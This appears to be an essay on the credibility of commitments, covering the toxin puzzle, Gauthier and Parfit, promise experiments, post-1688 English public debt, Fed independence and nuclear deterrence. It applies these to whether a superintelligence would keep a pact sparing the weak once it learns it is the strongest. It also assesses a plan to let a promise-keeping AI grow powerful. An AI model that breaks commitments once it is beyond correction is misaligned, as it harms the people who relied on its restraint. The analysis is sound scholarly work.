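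In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou suggests that if rational agents can be resolute, paying for commitment devices that penalize or remove one's own options may be "needlessly roundabout". Agents would then need such devices only to make up for irrational wavering. This would matter a great deal to an agent with nobody above it to hold a deposit it would lose by abandoning its plan. But the claim depends on rational resoluteness being possible, which Kavka's puzzle calls into question. Even a resolute agent also has to convince others that it is resolute, which the hitchhiker can do because he would blush if he were lying.

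### Gauthier's two attempts

David Gauthier, a Canadian philosopher who wanted to show that it is rational to keep agreements, began by asking what kind of agent does best. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, describes the two kinds Gauthier distinguished. A straightforward maximizer keeps an agreement only when keeping it brings the best results. A constrained maximizer keeps a mutually beneficial agreement if, given how likely the others are to keep theirs, she expects to do better by keeping it than she would if nobody cooperated.

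In the prisoners' game, a prisoner who stays silent gets 3 if the other is also silent and 0 if he confesses. If both confess, each gets 2. A constrained maximizer therefore stays silent when she thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to stay silent. She confesses against a known cheat.

Whether this disposition pays depends on how well people can read one another. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximizers, *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other, and *q* the chance that a straightforward maximizer fools one of them. When neither happens, both players confess and get 2. A constrained maximizer gains 1 from each success and loses 2 each time somebody fools her, so she averages 2 + *rp* − 2(1 − *r*)*q*. A straightforward maximizer gains 2 from each victim and averages 2 + 2*rq*. The constrained maximizer does better when

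*p*/*q* > 2/*r*.

If half the population is constrained, mutual recognition has to be more than four times as likely as deception. Gauthier derived a general version of this condition in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Under this condition, as under the one on the share of agents who are bound, joining the cooperators is more attractive when there are already many of them.

This shows at most that the disposition is worth having. The hitchhiker at the cash machine can agree that it was worth having in the desert and still ask why he should pay now. Gauthier first answered that if it was rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it. He later found this too broad, because it would require people to stick to plans that had turned out disastrously.

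Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, proposes a different test. An agent should honour an assurance if, when the time comes, honouring it leaves her better off than if she had never given it. He returns to Hume's farmers, but now one is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so his reputation no longer matters. That farmer should still help his neighbour, because without the promise he would have had to harvest alone. But someone who carelessly promises to meet a friend, forgetting that she needs the time to prepare for an important interview, may stay at home, because keeping the promise would leave her worse off than if she had never made it.

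An agent should keep an assurance if doing so leaves him better off than if he had given none, even if a different assurance would have served him better. Suppose a buyer offers $100 for something the seller would have sold for $50. If the item is worth more than $100 to the buyer, he should still pay in full, since nobody would deal with a buyer who felt free to cancel every offer he later thought too high.

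The hitchhiker passes the test easily, because he ends up $1,000 poorer but would otherwise have died. Gauthier also thinks the woman should drink the toxin, since a day's illness with $1 million is better than no illness and no money. Threats usually fail the test. Suppose one farmer threatens to let a shared lane fall into ruin unless his neighbour helps maintain it. If the neighbour refuses anyway, carrying out the threat leaves the farmer worse off than if he had never made it. A rational agent who knows this can't sincerely make the threat.

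When luck affects the outcome, the test can rule out a promise that an agent expects to benefit from. In another of his examples, an agent gets 5 if he makes no deal. If he promises to return a neighbour's help, there is an 80% chance that the exchange will be worth 8 to him and a 20% chance that it will be worth 0. Promising is worth 6.4 on average, so he would like to do it. But if he is unlucky, returning the help leaves him with 0 instead of 5, so under the test he need not return it. The most he can sincerely promise is to return the help if he is lucky. That promise is worth 8 to the neighbour, who can get 9 without a deal and so refuses.

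The cooperation argument has the same structure as this example. A superintelligence that doesn't know its rank would gain on average by joining the pact, provided that enough others are bound. If it then learns that it is the strongest, it will never need anyone's mercy, and sparing the weak leaves it worse off than if it had never joined. Under Gauthier's test, it is therefore no longer bound by its promise, which is the one everyone else needed.

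Gauthier partly repairs the problem by applying the test to whole policies, so that an agent can offset a loss in one case with gains in others. A powerful agent could then have reason to go on sparing others if it had once been weak and had survived because something stronger saw that it was bound, but not if it had always been the strongest. Gauthier also excludes any commitment that, if it failed, would lose the agent more than the policy could ever gain. He admits that this prevents some agents from making commitments that would have been good bets.

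### Regret, and choosing as if one did not know

Bratman's *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (2009) takes a position between sophistication and resoluteness. According to Alberts's *Bratman on Intending*, Bratman argues that resoluteness leaves people too little room to act on a new ranking of their options, while sophistication can't explain why they should sometimes stick to a plan even after their ranking changes. He therefore proposes that an agent should keep to her plan if she would later regret having dropped it.

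The pianist will regret a second glass once she has played badly, so she should stop at one. But a woman who pours the toxin away wakes up healthy and rich, with nothing to regret. On Bratman's view, then, she shouldn't drink it, and if she realises this beforehand, she can't intend to. The hitchhiker won't regret keeping his $1,000 either, unless he has a conscience, which would already count in his payoffs. Bratman's view thus helps someone like Ulysses, whose preferences change for a while and then change back, but not the farmer, who wants the same thing throughout. A superintelligence with steady goals would be in the farmer's position.

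Yudkowsky and Soares defend functional decision theory, which treats a decision as the output of a procedure that may also run elsewhere. When the driver reads the man's face, she predicts what his procedure will produce at the cash machine. If it produces "pay", he gets the ride, so he should pay. Evidential decision theory recommended cooperating with a similar agent in Oesterheld's games, but it doesn't recommend paying here, because the man already knows at the cash machine that he is safe and paying gives him no further good news.

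An updateless agent, which Older Brother claimed to be, sticks to the policy that looked best beforehand. An extreme example is the case decision theorists call counterfactual mugging. Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he will pay an agent $1,000, but only if she is someone who would have given him $100 on heads. It lands heads, and he asks for the $100. Before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450. The updateless agent therefore pays, even though she knows she will get nothing in return.

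| View | The toxin | The cash machine | The lost coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated, with no device | Doesn't drink and gets no money | Wouldn't pay, so never leaves the desert | Doesn't pay |
| Keep plans one would regret dropping | Doesn't drink and gets no money | Wouldn't pay, so never leaves the desert | Doesn't pay |
| Keep an assurance if better off than with none | Drinks | Pays | Doesn't pay |
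| Resolute | Drinks | Pays | Pays if she adopted the plan before the toss |
| Updateless | Drinks | Pays | Pays even if she never made a plan |

The hitchhiker and the toxin drinker both receive something for their commitment. An agent that learns it is the strongest receives nothing for keeping the pact, like the person who lost the coin toss. Most of the philosophical debate has been about the two easier cases, and even if Gauthier were entirely right about them, that would not support the pact between superintelligences.

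### Is it rational to act on a disposition that was rational to adopt?

The case for drinking the toxin begins with what people would do to make sure that they drank it. Gauthier describes a person who spends the night strapped to a couch with a tube in her mouth and a timer set to release the toxin at eight in the morning. If the billionaire accepted this as proof of intention, most people would agree that a miserable night and a day's illness were worth $1 million. Surely it would be better for her to sleep in her own bed and simply decide to drink the toxin. The usual reply is that a rational person can't do this, even though it would be better if she could. Gauthier finds this reply strange, because nothing prevents her from drinking except her own theory about which reasons count, and that theory is supposed to help her get what she wants.

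Gauthier therefore judges ways of deliberating by all their effects, including the opportunities they open up. A person who can give sincere assurances has options that a straightforward maximizer lacks. Kavka's rational agent has to get around her own rationality to get the money, and Gauthier thinks an account of rationality without this defect is better.

Parfit argued for years that it could be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) imagines two people on a desert island, one of whom keeps threatening to set off a bomb unless the other obeys. The victim can avoid slavery only by becoming someone who ignores all threats, so he does. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier once accepted that the victim should refuse and die, because he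 had acquired the disposition for good reasons.

Gauthier's revised view required the disposition to have been beneficial over the agent's life as a whole. Parfit therefore changes the story so that ignoring threats has already saved the victim's life once, and rescuers have just landed on the beach. The disposition has benefited him overall, but it's absurd to die for a coconut minutes before being freed. Gauthier could revise his view again and require that the disposition be useful at the moment of acting. The man on the island could then rationally give up the coconut, but the hitchhiker could also rationally refuse to pay, because his trustworthiness is no longer useful to him once he reaches the cash machine.

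In another of Parfit's cases, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber sees that threats have become pointless. Taking the drug was rational. But while its effects last, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, and it would be odd to call that rational just because being insane was useful. Parfit makes a similar point about beliefs. If a demon rewarded people for believing that rational action requires a pink bow tie, they would have a reason to acquire the belief, but the belief would still be false.

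The drug case is less damaging to Gauthier than it looks. Burning manuscripts does nothing to deter the robber, so a better drug could have deterred him without making the man burn them. The driver, by contrast, gives the hitchhiker a ride because she foresees that he will pay, and she would not have been persuaded by a disposition that didn't include paying. The coconut case is harder to answer, because the victim's protection depended on his really being disposed to ignore the next threat. Parfit seems right that a disposition can be worth acquiring even if some of the acts it leads to are irrational.

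This weakens the cooperation argument less than one might expect, because Parfit and Gauthier agree that the hitchhiker should make himself trustworthy if he can. Parfit only denies that paying will be rational when the time comes. The practical question is whether someone who agrees with Parfit can still make himself pay. Parfit thinks he sometimes can, but he may need drugs, hypnosis or some other burdensome method. Believing Gauthier's theory might make it easier, but nobody can adopt a belief just because it would be useful.

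A mind that could edit its own decision procedure could get something like the effect of Parfit's drug without going mad. It could make itself keep the pact while believing that keeping it would be irrational. This internal commitment device would work whichever philosopher is right, but the mind would have to install it before learning its rank, and other agents would have to be able to find out about it.

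### What updateless choice costs

An updateless agent seems not to need such an installation, because it would keep the pact even if it had never thought about the matter before learning that it was the strongest. Soto, in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that this has a drawback. Suppose the mugger uses a mathematical fact instead of a coin, such as whether the trillionth digit of pi is even. An agent that learns the answer and acts on it stops caring about the case in which the answer is different, and so loses the benefit of having been willing to pay. So it has a reason not to learn the digit. But knowledge is usually useful, and the agent can't tell in advance which facts it would be better off without.

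An agent could try to learn everything and then ignore whatever is harmful. Soto argues that if its choice of what to ignore depends on everything it has learned, the harmful facts have already influenced it. Otherwise, the agent is simply being updateless again.

The problem gets worse when several such agents meet. Suppose two agents can each be aggressive or give way, and the worst outcome for both is mutual aggression. An agent that waits to see what the other does, or even thinks hard about it, may conclude that it should give way, and the other can exploit this. So each has an incentive to commit to aggression early, while it still knows very little. If both do, they get the worst outcome. Soto expects updateless agents to do worse on average in complex environments, partly because they keep acting on mistaken starting beliefs. He thinks it less likely than not that most superintelligences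 will settle on the same high degree of updatelessness.

An agent could keep the pact and still learn freely about physics and mathematics, as long as its policy towards the weak stayed the one it would have chosen before it knew its rank. This avoids many of the drawbacks of being updateless about everything, but two agents could still arrive at different policies if they started with different beliefs about how many powerful minds exist. An agent that was confident from the start that it had no superiors would see nothing to gain from mercy, even behind its own veil of ignorance.

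### How well people bind themselves

In *Promises and Partnership* (2006), the economists Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg tested whether people keep promises when nobody can punish them. They paired students anonymously for a single game. The first player could end the game with $5 each or trust the second. The second could then take $14 and leave the first with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave the first player $12 unless it came up on one particular number. Because of the die, a first player who got nothing couldn't be sure that the second had cheated.

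Without communication, 44% of the second players chose to roll, compared with 67% when they could first send a written message, which often contained a promise. The share of first players who trusted their partners also rose, from 56% to 74%. The two conditions had only 45 and 42 pairs, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. In a later experiment, Charness and Dufwenberg replaced the free-form messages with a ready-made promise that players could choose to send, and it had much less effect.

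People may keep promises because they care about their word or because they don't want to disappoint someone who is counting on them. Christoph Vanberg separated these motives in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008). Players exchanged messages, and then half of them received new partners. The players who had to decide whether to cooperate knew about the switch and could read any promise their new partner had already received, but their new partners did not know about the switch. A new partner who had received a promise therefore expected cooperation as much as an original partner did. Among players who had made a promise, 73% cooperated with the person they had promised, but only 54% cooperated with a new partner who had received a promise from someone else.

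So people keep promises partly because they gave their word and partly because of the expectations this creates. Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer (2017) varied how much reason people had to expect a promise to be kept, and found that promisers were more likely to keep their word when the other side had higher expectations.

A simpler explanation than resolute choice also fits these results. If a student would feel bad enough about breaking her word to give up $4, then keeping it is what she most wants to do at the time, and she doesn't face the kind of temptation that troubled Kavka. About a quarter of Vanberg's promisers broke a promise to the person they had made it to when only a few euros were at stake, and these experiments don't show how many of the others would have kept theirs if the sum had been much larger.

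Commitment devices offer another way to study whether agents can bind themselves by deciding to, since an agent that trusts its own resolve has no reason to use one. For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin worked with a rural bank in the Philippines to offer 710 customers a savings account that barred withdrawals until a date they chose or until they had saved an amount they chose. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, so the restriction was its only special feature, and 202 customers (28%) opened one. After a year, average balances in the whole group selected for the offer had grown by 81 percentage points more than in the control group. By 32 months the difference was no longer statistically significant.

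The other 72% might have been resolute enough to save without help, blind to their own weakness, or worried about needing the money in an emergency, and we can't tell from the figure how many were in each group. Andreou adds that suitable devices can be hard to find, and that people may procrastinate over looking for one even when they sincerely want to stop procrastinating. Those who do choose a device can choose badly. In another Philippine experiment, Anett John let savers set their own penalty for missing instalments, and 55% of those who signed up defaulted.

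### How common might strong commitment be?

One plan for surviving advanced AI depends on a much more demanding version of the ability. Humans would find an "honorable AI", a mind of about human intelligence that keeps its promises even in extreme situations. They would ask it to prevent anyone from building dangerous AI for 1,000 years, offer it half the universe in return, and then let it become powerful enough to do as it liked.

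The plan's author reasons that a mind that never lies can answer the offer only with a truthful yes or a truthful no. If the mind prefers the deal to nothing and can become someone who will keep it, it will do so and then say yes. The same ability could endanger its owner, since a kidnapper might extract a promise of half her income for life. The author answers that an honorable mind should follow the policy it would have wanted others to know about beforehand, which includes refusing unfair deals.

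He thinks the ability to make real commitments is fairly natural in humans, though rarer and harder than strict honesty, especially if the commitment has to survive a million years of learning and growth. If you picked a random planet where evolution had produced creatures of human intelligence, and then a random creature from it, he estimates the chance that it would be honorable enough at one in ten billion or more.

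He thinks at least 100 living humans would be suitable, which is about 10⁻⁸ of the population. He also thinks at least one planet in 100 would produce creatures as suitable as humans. Multiplying 10⁻⁸ by 10⁻² gives 10⁻¹⁰.

Both inputs are guesses. The figure of 100 humans rests on the author's confidence that he could pick out such people from their track records and from what they have written about cases like the hitchhiker. But no human has ever had to keep a promise for a million years, or after becoming too powerful for anyone to punish. The figure for planets generalizes from Earth alone. The author wouldn't think much worse of the plan if the true chance were 10⁻¹⁵, and would be very surprised only if it were below about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. He also warns that the chance could be far lower for an AI that developed by practising mathematics and engineering.

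Even if the estimate is right, someone still has to find the honorable mind among the others. Suppose one mind in ten billion is honorable, and a test passes every honorable mind but also passes one in a million dishonorable ones. For every honorable mind, the test would pass about 10,000 dishonorable ones, all of which would have promised to keep the deal.

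## The English Crown after 1688: how a ruler whom no court can punish came to be trusted

A London merchant in 1620 could sue a neighbour who did not repay a loan, but he had no such remedy against the king, who appointed the judges and could dismiss them. The power that lets a ruler enforce contracts and protect property also lets him break his own contracts and seize property. His subjects know this, so he may be unable to borrow even when he intends to repay. This is the problem of the sovereign borrower, who is in the farmer's position except that he also commands the blacksmith.

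His one reason to repay is that he will want to borrow again. Suppose he owes £110,000, and a good name among lenders is worth £20,000 a year to him from next year onwards. If he discounts the future at 10% a year, his good name is worth £20,000 ÷ 0.10 = £200,000 today, so he repays. Then a war breaks out in which he may lose his throne, so he discounts later years at 25%. His good name is now worth only £80,000, which is less than he owes, so he keeps the money.

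Douglass North and Barry Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, made England the standard example of how a ruler whom no court can punish can come to be trusted. They thought reputation alone was too weak in early modern Europe, where wars were frequent and increasingly expensive. Kings also cheated one group of lenders once they had found another. For example, Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews in the late thirteenth century, after Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale.

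### The Stuarts and their creditors

The Stuart kings, who ruled England from 1603, obtained most of their loans by threatening the lenders. In 1617 James I raised almost £100,000 in London at 10% for one year. A year later he paid the interest but refused to return the principal, and made the lenders renew the loan. He then paid no interest for several years, and the lenders did not get their money back until 1628. James also sold the title of baronet for £1,095, promising to create only a fixed number. He sold more, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220.

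His son Charles I lost a civil war and was executed, and England had no king until 1660. Charles II, who took the throne that year, was at first a better borrower. His government set aside particular taxes for particular loans and repaid lenders in strict order, so that it could not favour some over others. But in 1672, the year England went to war with the Dutch, it suspended payment on more than £1 million of debt, an event known as the Stop of the Exchequer (the royal treasury). The whole government spent about £1.4 million in 1680. The creditors had to accept long-term debt in place of their short-term notes, and the Crown still owed them much of the interest in 1688.

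Charles had procedures for repaying his lenders, but he could suspend those procedures on his own authority. Cox (2012) points out in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* that the Stop spared loans that Parliament had authorised but not those the king had contracted alone. Lenders therefore knew sixteen years before the Revolution that Parliament's consent made a loan safer.

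### Who gained a veto

James II had already shut most of his opponents out of Parliament when, in 1688, he turned on his own supporters too. The two groups joined to remove him in the Glorious Revolution, and Parliament gave the throne to William and Mary on new terms. North and Weingast argue that these terms stopped the Crown from breaking its promises in the ways earlier kings had.

| What earlier kings had done | What changed | Who could now block it |
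|---|---|---|
| Rewritten the terms of loans | The Crown needed Parliament's assent | Parliament |
| Raised money without Parliament | Parliament limited the Crown's own revenues and audited its spending | Parliament |
| Made rules by decree and enforced them in royal courts | Decrees became subject to the common law | The ordinary courts |
| Dismissed judges who ruled against them | Judges kept their posts during good behaviour | Both houses of Parliament |

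The Crown could now change the terms of a loan only with the agreement of Parliament, which represented the wealthy people who stood to lose by the change. King William had two reasons to accept this limit. Parliament had removed two kings within forty years and might remove a third. It also agreed to vote enough taxes to keep the government solvent, which let him fight the war he wanted against France.

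North and Weingast also explain why Parliament, whose members were no more virtuous than the king, did not rob lenders itself. Part of their answer is that Parliament could not spend alone, because only the Crown could propose an expenditure and only Parliament could grant the money. The courts were independent of both. And the Whigs, the party that dominated the new regime, drew their support from commercial families who wanted the government to leave their business alone.

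Parliament also began to assign a new tax to each long-term loan in advance, so the king no longer decided each year whether to pay the interest. In 1694 the government invited the subscribers to a large loan to form a company, the Bank of England, which could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent. New loans went through the Bank, so a king who stopped paying on an old loan would have had trouble using the money from a new one. In the farm example, the blacksmith might have sold the plough back to the farmer, but the Bank's owners were the creditors, so they had far less reason to let the Crown off. The organisers expected the 1694 loan to sell slowly, but investors took a third of it on the first day.

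### Debt and interest rates

After the Revolution people lent the government far more than they ever had before. These are North and Weingast's figures.

| Year | Government debt | Interest on long-term loans |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | £1.0 million | None made; 6–30% on short-term loans |
| 1695 | £8.4 million | 14% in 1693; 8–14% in 1694 |
| 1697 | £16.7 million | 6.3% |
| 1720 | £54.0 million | 5% in 1721 |
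| 1730 | £51.4 million | 3% in 1731 |

In nine years the government's debt rose from 2–3% of national income to about 40%. North and Weingast reason that if the government had merely wanted to borrow more, interest rates would have risen. They fell instead, so lenders must have come to think default less likely.

Their interest figures are weaker evidence than the debt. The first rate in the series, 14%, dates from five years after the Revolution, and there is no earlier long-term rate to compare it with. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, found that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of wars and instability. British rates also moved with Dutch ones, which suggests that lenders were often reacting to events across Europe. Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries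 that protected property less. Sussman and Yafeh conclude that financial markets do not reward institutional reform in the short run.

In *Partisan Politics and Public Debt* (2007), the political scientist David Stasavage attributed the delay to party politics. Many of the government's creditors supported the Whigs, while the Tories represented landowners, whose taxes helped pay the interest. Stasavage argued that lenders could rely on Parliament's veto only while the Whigs controlled Parliament, and that the Whigs gained lasting control only after 1715. His account fits the dates of the lowest interest rates better than one based on 1688 alone.

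The economic historian Gregory Clark made a broader attack in 1996, arguing that English property had been secure long before the Revolution and that interest rates show no break at that point. His later chapter *Institutions* uses land prices as evidence, since war and confiscation usually lower them. Between 1200 and 1349 the real price of English farmland barely changed from one decade to the next, while land near Ghent lost more than 80% of its value during the fighting over Dutch independence. Clark adds that the Revolution was at first bad for taxpayers. Government spending averaged 2.2% of national income from 1600 to 1688 and quickly rose above 10%, almost all of it for war.

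This is a serious objection to the idea that 1688 made property safe and so led to the Industrial Revolution. It counts less against the claim about public debt, because a farmer's land could be safe while lending to the king was reckless. Clark's spending figures even support that narrower claim, since a king with less freedom of action raised several times as much money.

Cox defends the Revolution's importance but explains it differently. He argues that no one could have held a veto over default. The taxes assigned to a loan often brought in too little to repay it, and either the king or Parliament could then cause a default by refusing a new tax. Parliament instead gained a veto over new debt, which William conceded only in 1693, when he badly needed money for the war.

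Parliament could extract this concession because it had stopped granting kings their revenue for life. It gave William the customs duties for six months, then another six, then a year. Cox measures the resulting pressure with the formula

*T*(1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ / (*P* + *T*),

where *T* is the annual revenue that Parliament could end, *P* is the king's permanent revenue, *n* is the number of years before Parliament could act, and *r* is the rate at which the king discounted the future. About £2.2 million of William's £2.9 million could lapse within a year. At a discount rate of 10%, this gives 2.2 ÷ 1.1 ÷ 2.9, or about 69%. For James II the figure was 7%.

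Parliament's threat to cut off the king's money was not fully credible, because doing so with an army in the field might lose the war. Over time Parliament found a less damaging penalty. By convention the king had to act on his ministers' advice, and Parliament could withhold money until he dismissed a minister whose advice it disliked. Kings usually preferred to dismiss the minister, so Parliament seldom had to withhold the money.

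Cox also replies that the amount lent is a better measure of trust than the interest rate. A lender who distrusts a king can't just charge him more, because a higher rate gives the king more to gain by defaulting. It is safer to lend him little, for a short time, or not at all. England had no long-term funded debt until 1693, but it had £1.2 million by 1695 and £29.6 million by 1715. War explains why William wanted the money, but the Stuarts had wanted money too, and nobody would willingly lend it to them for long periods. The evidence therefore supports a real change in the Crown's credibility, but it began in 1693 rather than 1688, and it took decades more before Britain could borrow as cheaply as its best continental rivals.

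### Does giving up power make a ruler credible?

In the early 1690s, the English Crown paid 10% on short-term loans, while France could borrow long-term at 5% and Austria at 5–6%, according to figures that Cox takes from the historian Stephan Epstein. The usual lesson from England, that a ruler gains credibility by giving up power, cannot fully explain these rates, because it implies that absolute monarchs should have paid the highest interest in Europe.

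Cox's explanation is that these monarchs controlled their own taxes. The long-term debt of Castile, the largest Spanish kingdom, rose from 5 million ducats in 1515 to 83 million in 1600, but its revenue rose almost as fast. An English king who needed a new tax to repay a loan first had to persuade Parliament, and lenders doubted that he would try. They cared whether a borrower could raise the money to repay them, as well as whether he could refuse to. *Political and Institutional Development in England* (Koyama 2026) cites research finding that eighteenth-century England was the only European country to combine a highly capable state with strong limits on its executive.

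The narrower lesson is that a ruler gains credibility by giving up the power to break a promise while keeping the power to carry it out. A borrower needs a great deal of power to carry out his promise, since he has to raise the money. An agent that has promised to spare the weak needs hardly any, because it only has to leave them alone. But the strength it could use against them is the same strength it uses for everything else, so it can't easily give up the power to harm them and keep the rest.

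The Stuarts did not give up power willingly, although they might have been richer if they had. Parliament repeatedly offered them money in return for limits on their power, and they refused. North and Weingast stress that the Crown's opponents imposed the limits, often violently, and would probably have failed if the king had had a standing army.

In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), the economist Daron Acemoglu considered why such bargains fail. The Coase theorem, named after the economist Ronald Coase, holds that people who can bargain at no cost and enforce their contracts will reach an efficient outcome, whoever starts with the legal rights. A political version would hold that countries end up with efficient policies whoever is in power, because those who suffer from a bad policy could pay the ruler to drop it. Acemoglu argues that nobody can enforce a contract against the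 group that controls the state, because the state enforces contracts.

A ruler and his people can fail to make a deal that would benefit both, because whoever holds power afterwards can break it. Suppose a country produces 60 a year and its ruler takes 30. If the people could be sure he would take only 50 from a larger output, they would invest and produce 100, and both sides would gain. But once they have invested, he can take 80, so they do not invest. He might instead offer to resign in return for a pension of 50 a year, but once he has resigned, the people hold the power and have no reason to pay him.

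The more a ruler could take from others, the more they gain from his restraint and the less reason they have to believe it will last. England partly avoided this problem because neither the king nor Parliament had all the power. The king needed Parliament's taxes, and Parliament wanted a king to run the government and fight the French. States with no common superior can find a similar balance, but a superintelligence far stronger than everything around it cannot, so it would have to make its restraint credible through a lasting change to its own decision procedure.

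### Central banks as a modern test

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that a government can face this problem even if it wants exactly what its citizens want. One of their examples is a flood plain. It would be best if nobody built there, and the government can announce that it will never pay for flood defences. But once people have built houses, protecting them is the better policy, and because people foresee this, they build.

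Their main example was inflation. Suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation is what people expected. Each point of inflation above that lowers unemployment by one point, because prices rise faster than the wages people have already agreed and firms hire more workers. Inflation below expectations raises unemployment at the same rate. Let the harm to the country be the unemployment rate plus a quarter of the square of the inflation rate.

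| | Harm if inflation is 0% | Harm if inflation is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| **People expect 0%** | 5 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| **People expect 2%** | 7 | 5 + 1 = 6 |

Whatever people expect, the government does better by choosing 2%. People know this, so they expect 2%, and the harm is 6. If the government could bind itself to 0%, the harm would be only 5. The government is tempted to choose 2% after people have agreed their wages.

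One solution is to hand the decision to a central bank that cares only about inflation, which would choose 0% in either row. This works only if the government can't overrule or replace the bankers when it is tempted, but the government makes the laws that protect them.

President Donald Trump has tested this protection in the United States. Governors of the Federal Reserve (Fed), the country's central bank, serve fourteen-year terms, and the president can remove them only "for cause". Trump wanted lower interest rates. In August 2025 he told one governor, Lisa Cook, that he was removing her over alleged mortgage fraud, which she denies. No earlier president had tried to fire a governor, according to WDIY's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can stay in her job* (2026).

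The Supreme Court ruled for Cook by 5–4 on June 29, 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the majority held that protecting governors from removal without cause was constitutional, that courts could review a removal, and that Cook should have had notice and a hearing. It did not fully define "cause". On the same day the Court struck down similar protection for the Federal Trade Commission. Kathryn Judge, a law professor, argued in AP's *What the Supreme Court's ruling in the Cook case means* (2026) that the Fed's independence was less robust than before because it was the only agency of its kind left.

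WTTW's *Supreme Court Says Fed's Cook Can Keep Her Job for Now* (2026) reported that, according to a footnote in the ruling, nothing forbade Trump from "trying again" as long as he gave Cook notice and a chance to respond. The White House has since called a hearing on the allegations. Her lawyer said she had no legal obligation to appear, according to CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes*.

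Trump also faced obstacles outside the courts. The Justice Department opened a criminal investigation of Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, over the cost of renovating two buildings. It dropped the case after a Republican senator threatened to block Trump's choice to succeed Powell, as WDIY reported. Powell then stayed on as an ordinary governor, which left Trump without a seat to fill.

In September 2026 the Fed raised its main interest rate to 3.75–4.00% against the wishes of Trump, who had chosen its chair, Kevin Warsh. Inflation was above the Fed's 2% target. The Straits Times' *Trump says Fed chair Kevin Warsh called him* (2026) reported in early December that a second rise was likely within days, while Trump was still calling for a cut. So far the president has not been able to set interest rates, though he has put the Fed under more pressure than it had faced in decades.

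The November elections strengthened the Fed's position. Hindustan Times' *The Democratic surge will cap Trump's reach at the Fed* reports that Trump was one seat short of a majority on the board when the Democrats won control of the Senate, which confirms new governors. Mint's *The midterms give Fed more room to raise rates* points out that removing Cook would now gain him less, because he could no longer count on replacing her with an ally.

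The commitment can still be reversed. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could remove the "for cause" protection by amending the law. The Fed keeps its independence because several groups would have to agree to end it, and at least one of them usually has something to lose. English lenders got their interest for much the same reason.

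## Nuclear retaliation: threats made automatic, and the danger when both sides can commit

Two nuclear states have no court or parliament above them. Each protects itself by deterrence, threatening a response that would make an attack not worthwhile. The threat has to persuade the enemy before the attack, but the state decides only afterwards whether to carry it out. By then a surprise strike may have killed most of its people. Firing the surviving missiles would kill millions of civilians on the other side, bring nobody back, and might provoke a second strike on whoever is left. An attacker who expects the victim to reason this way has less to fear from retaliation.

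The neighbour's threat to wreck the farmer's barn had the same defect. Brams and Kilgour pointed out in *Optimal Deterrence* (1985) that the superpowers kept making such threats even though carrying them out could lead to the worst outcome for both.

### Intending what one should never do

Five years before the toxin puzzle, Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, described a nation that can probably prevent an attack only by really intending to retaliate, because spies or leaks would be likely to expose a bluff. The intention would very likely work. But if the attack came anyway, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, because retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and might spread enough fallout to destroy the human race.

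Kavka drew three conclusions that sound absurd: it is right for the nation's leader to intend something that it would be wrong to do, a rational and morally good leader cannot form that intention, and such a leader should therefore try to corrupt himself.

People usually judge an intention by the act it aims at. A man who means to kill his neighbour at the next insult is bad even if the insult never comes. But an intention to retaliate also has effects of its own, because the enemy responds to it, and if it deters an attack, the leader never has to act on it. Kavka thinks these effects should determine how we judge the intention when so many lives depend on them.

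The leader can't form the intention just by resolving to, for the same reason that the woman in the toxin puzzle couldn't. He would first have to change his values, perhaps through re-education that taught him to put revenge above innocent lives. By the same argument, a leader who is already vengeful would be wrong to reform. The philosopher Thomas Nagel had called the idea of justifiably sacrificing one's moral integrity incoherent, since anyone with a good enough justification has kept it. Kavka replied that a person can act rightly now and become a worse person later as a result.

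The leader could also hand the decision to somebody known to be eager for revenge, or to a machine that retaliates automatically.

Kavka conceded that real cases of this kind are probably rare, because bluffing usually has a good chance of working. The philosopher David Lewis agreed with most of Kavka's analysis but stressed in *Devil's Bargains* that not every case of deterrence is paradoxical. An attacker facing a thousand missiles has to consider what will happen if it has misjudged the victim, and even a small chance of retaliation may deter it.

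### Threatening a risk instead of a war

Schelling built a theory on such chances in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In what he called a threat that leaves something to chance, one side takes steps that might start a war without anyone intending it. For example, it might send troops into a disputed area, where a frightened officer or a false alarm could set off the fighting.

Suppose a territory is worth 10 to an invader and 30 to its defender, and each would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. The defender won't deliberately start a nuclear war over something worth 30. But it could respond to an invasion by creating a 2% risk of war unless the invader withdraws. By staying, the invader would lose 20 on average to keep something worth 10, so it should leave. The defender would also lose 20 on average if it had to run the risk, but for something worth 30. Any risk between 1% and 3% would work.

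This threat is credible because the defender would be willing to carry it out. But if the invader misjudges the situation and stays, there is a one-in-fifty chance of a war neither side wants.

### The Soviet Dead Hand

Soviet planners also had to worry about whether they could retaliate. A strike on Moscow could kill everyone with the authority to order a launch, leaving the surviving missiles unused. To prevent this, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, known informally as the Dead Hand. It went on duty in 1985, as the journalist David Hoffman wrote in West Hawaii Today (2012).

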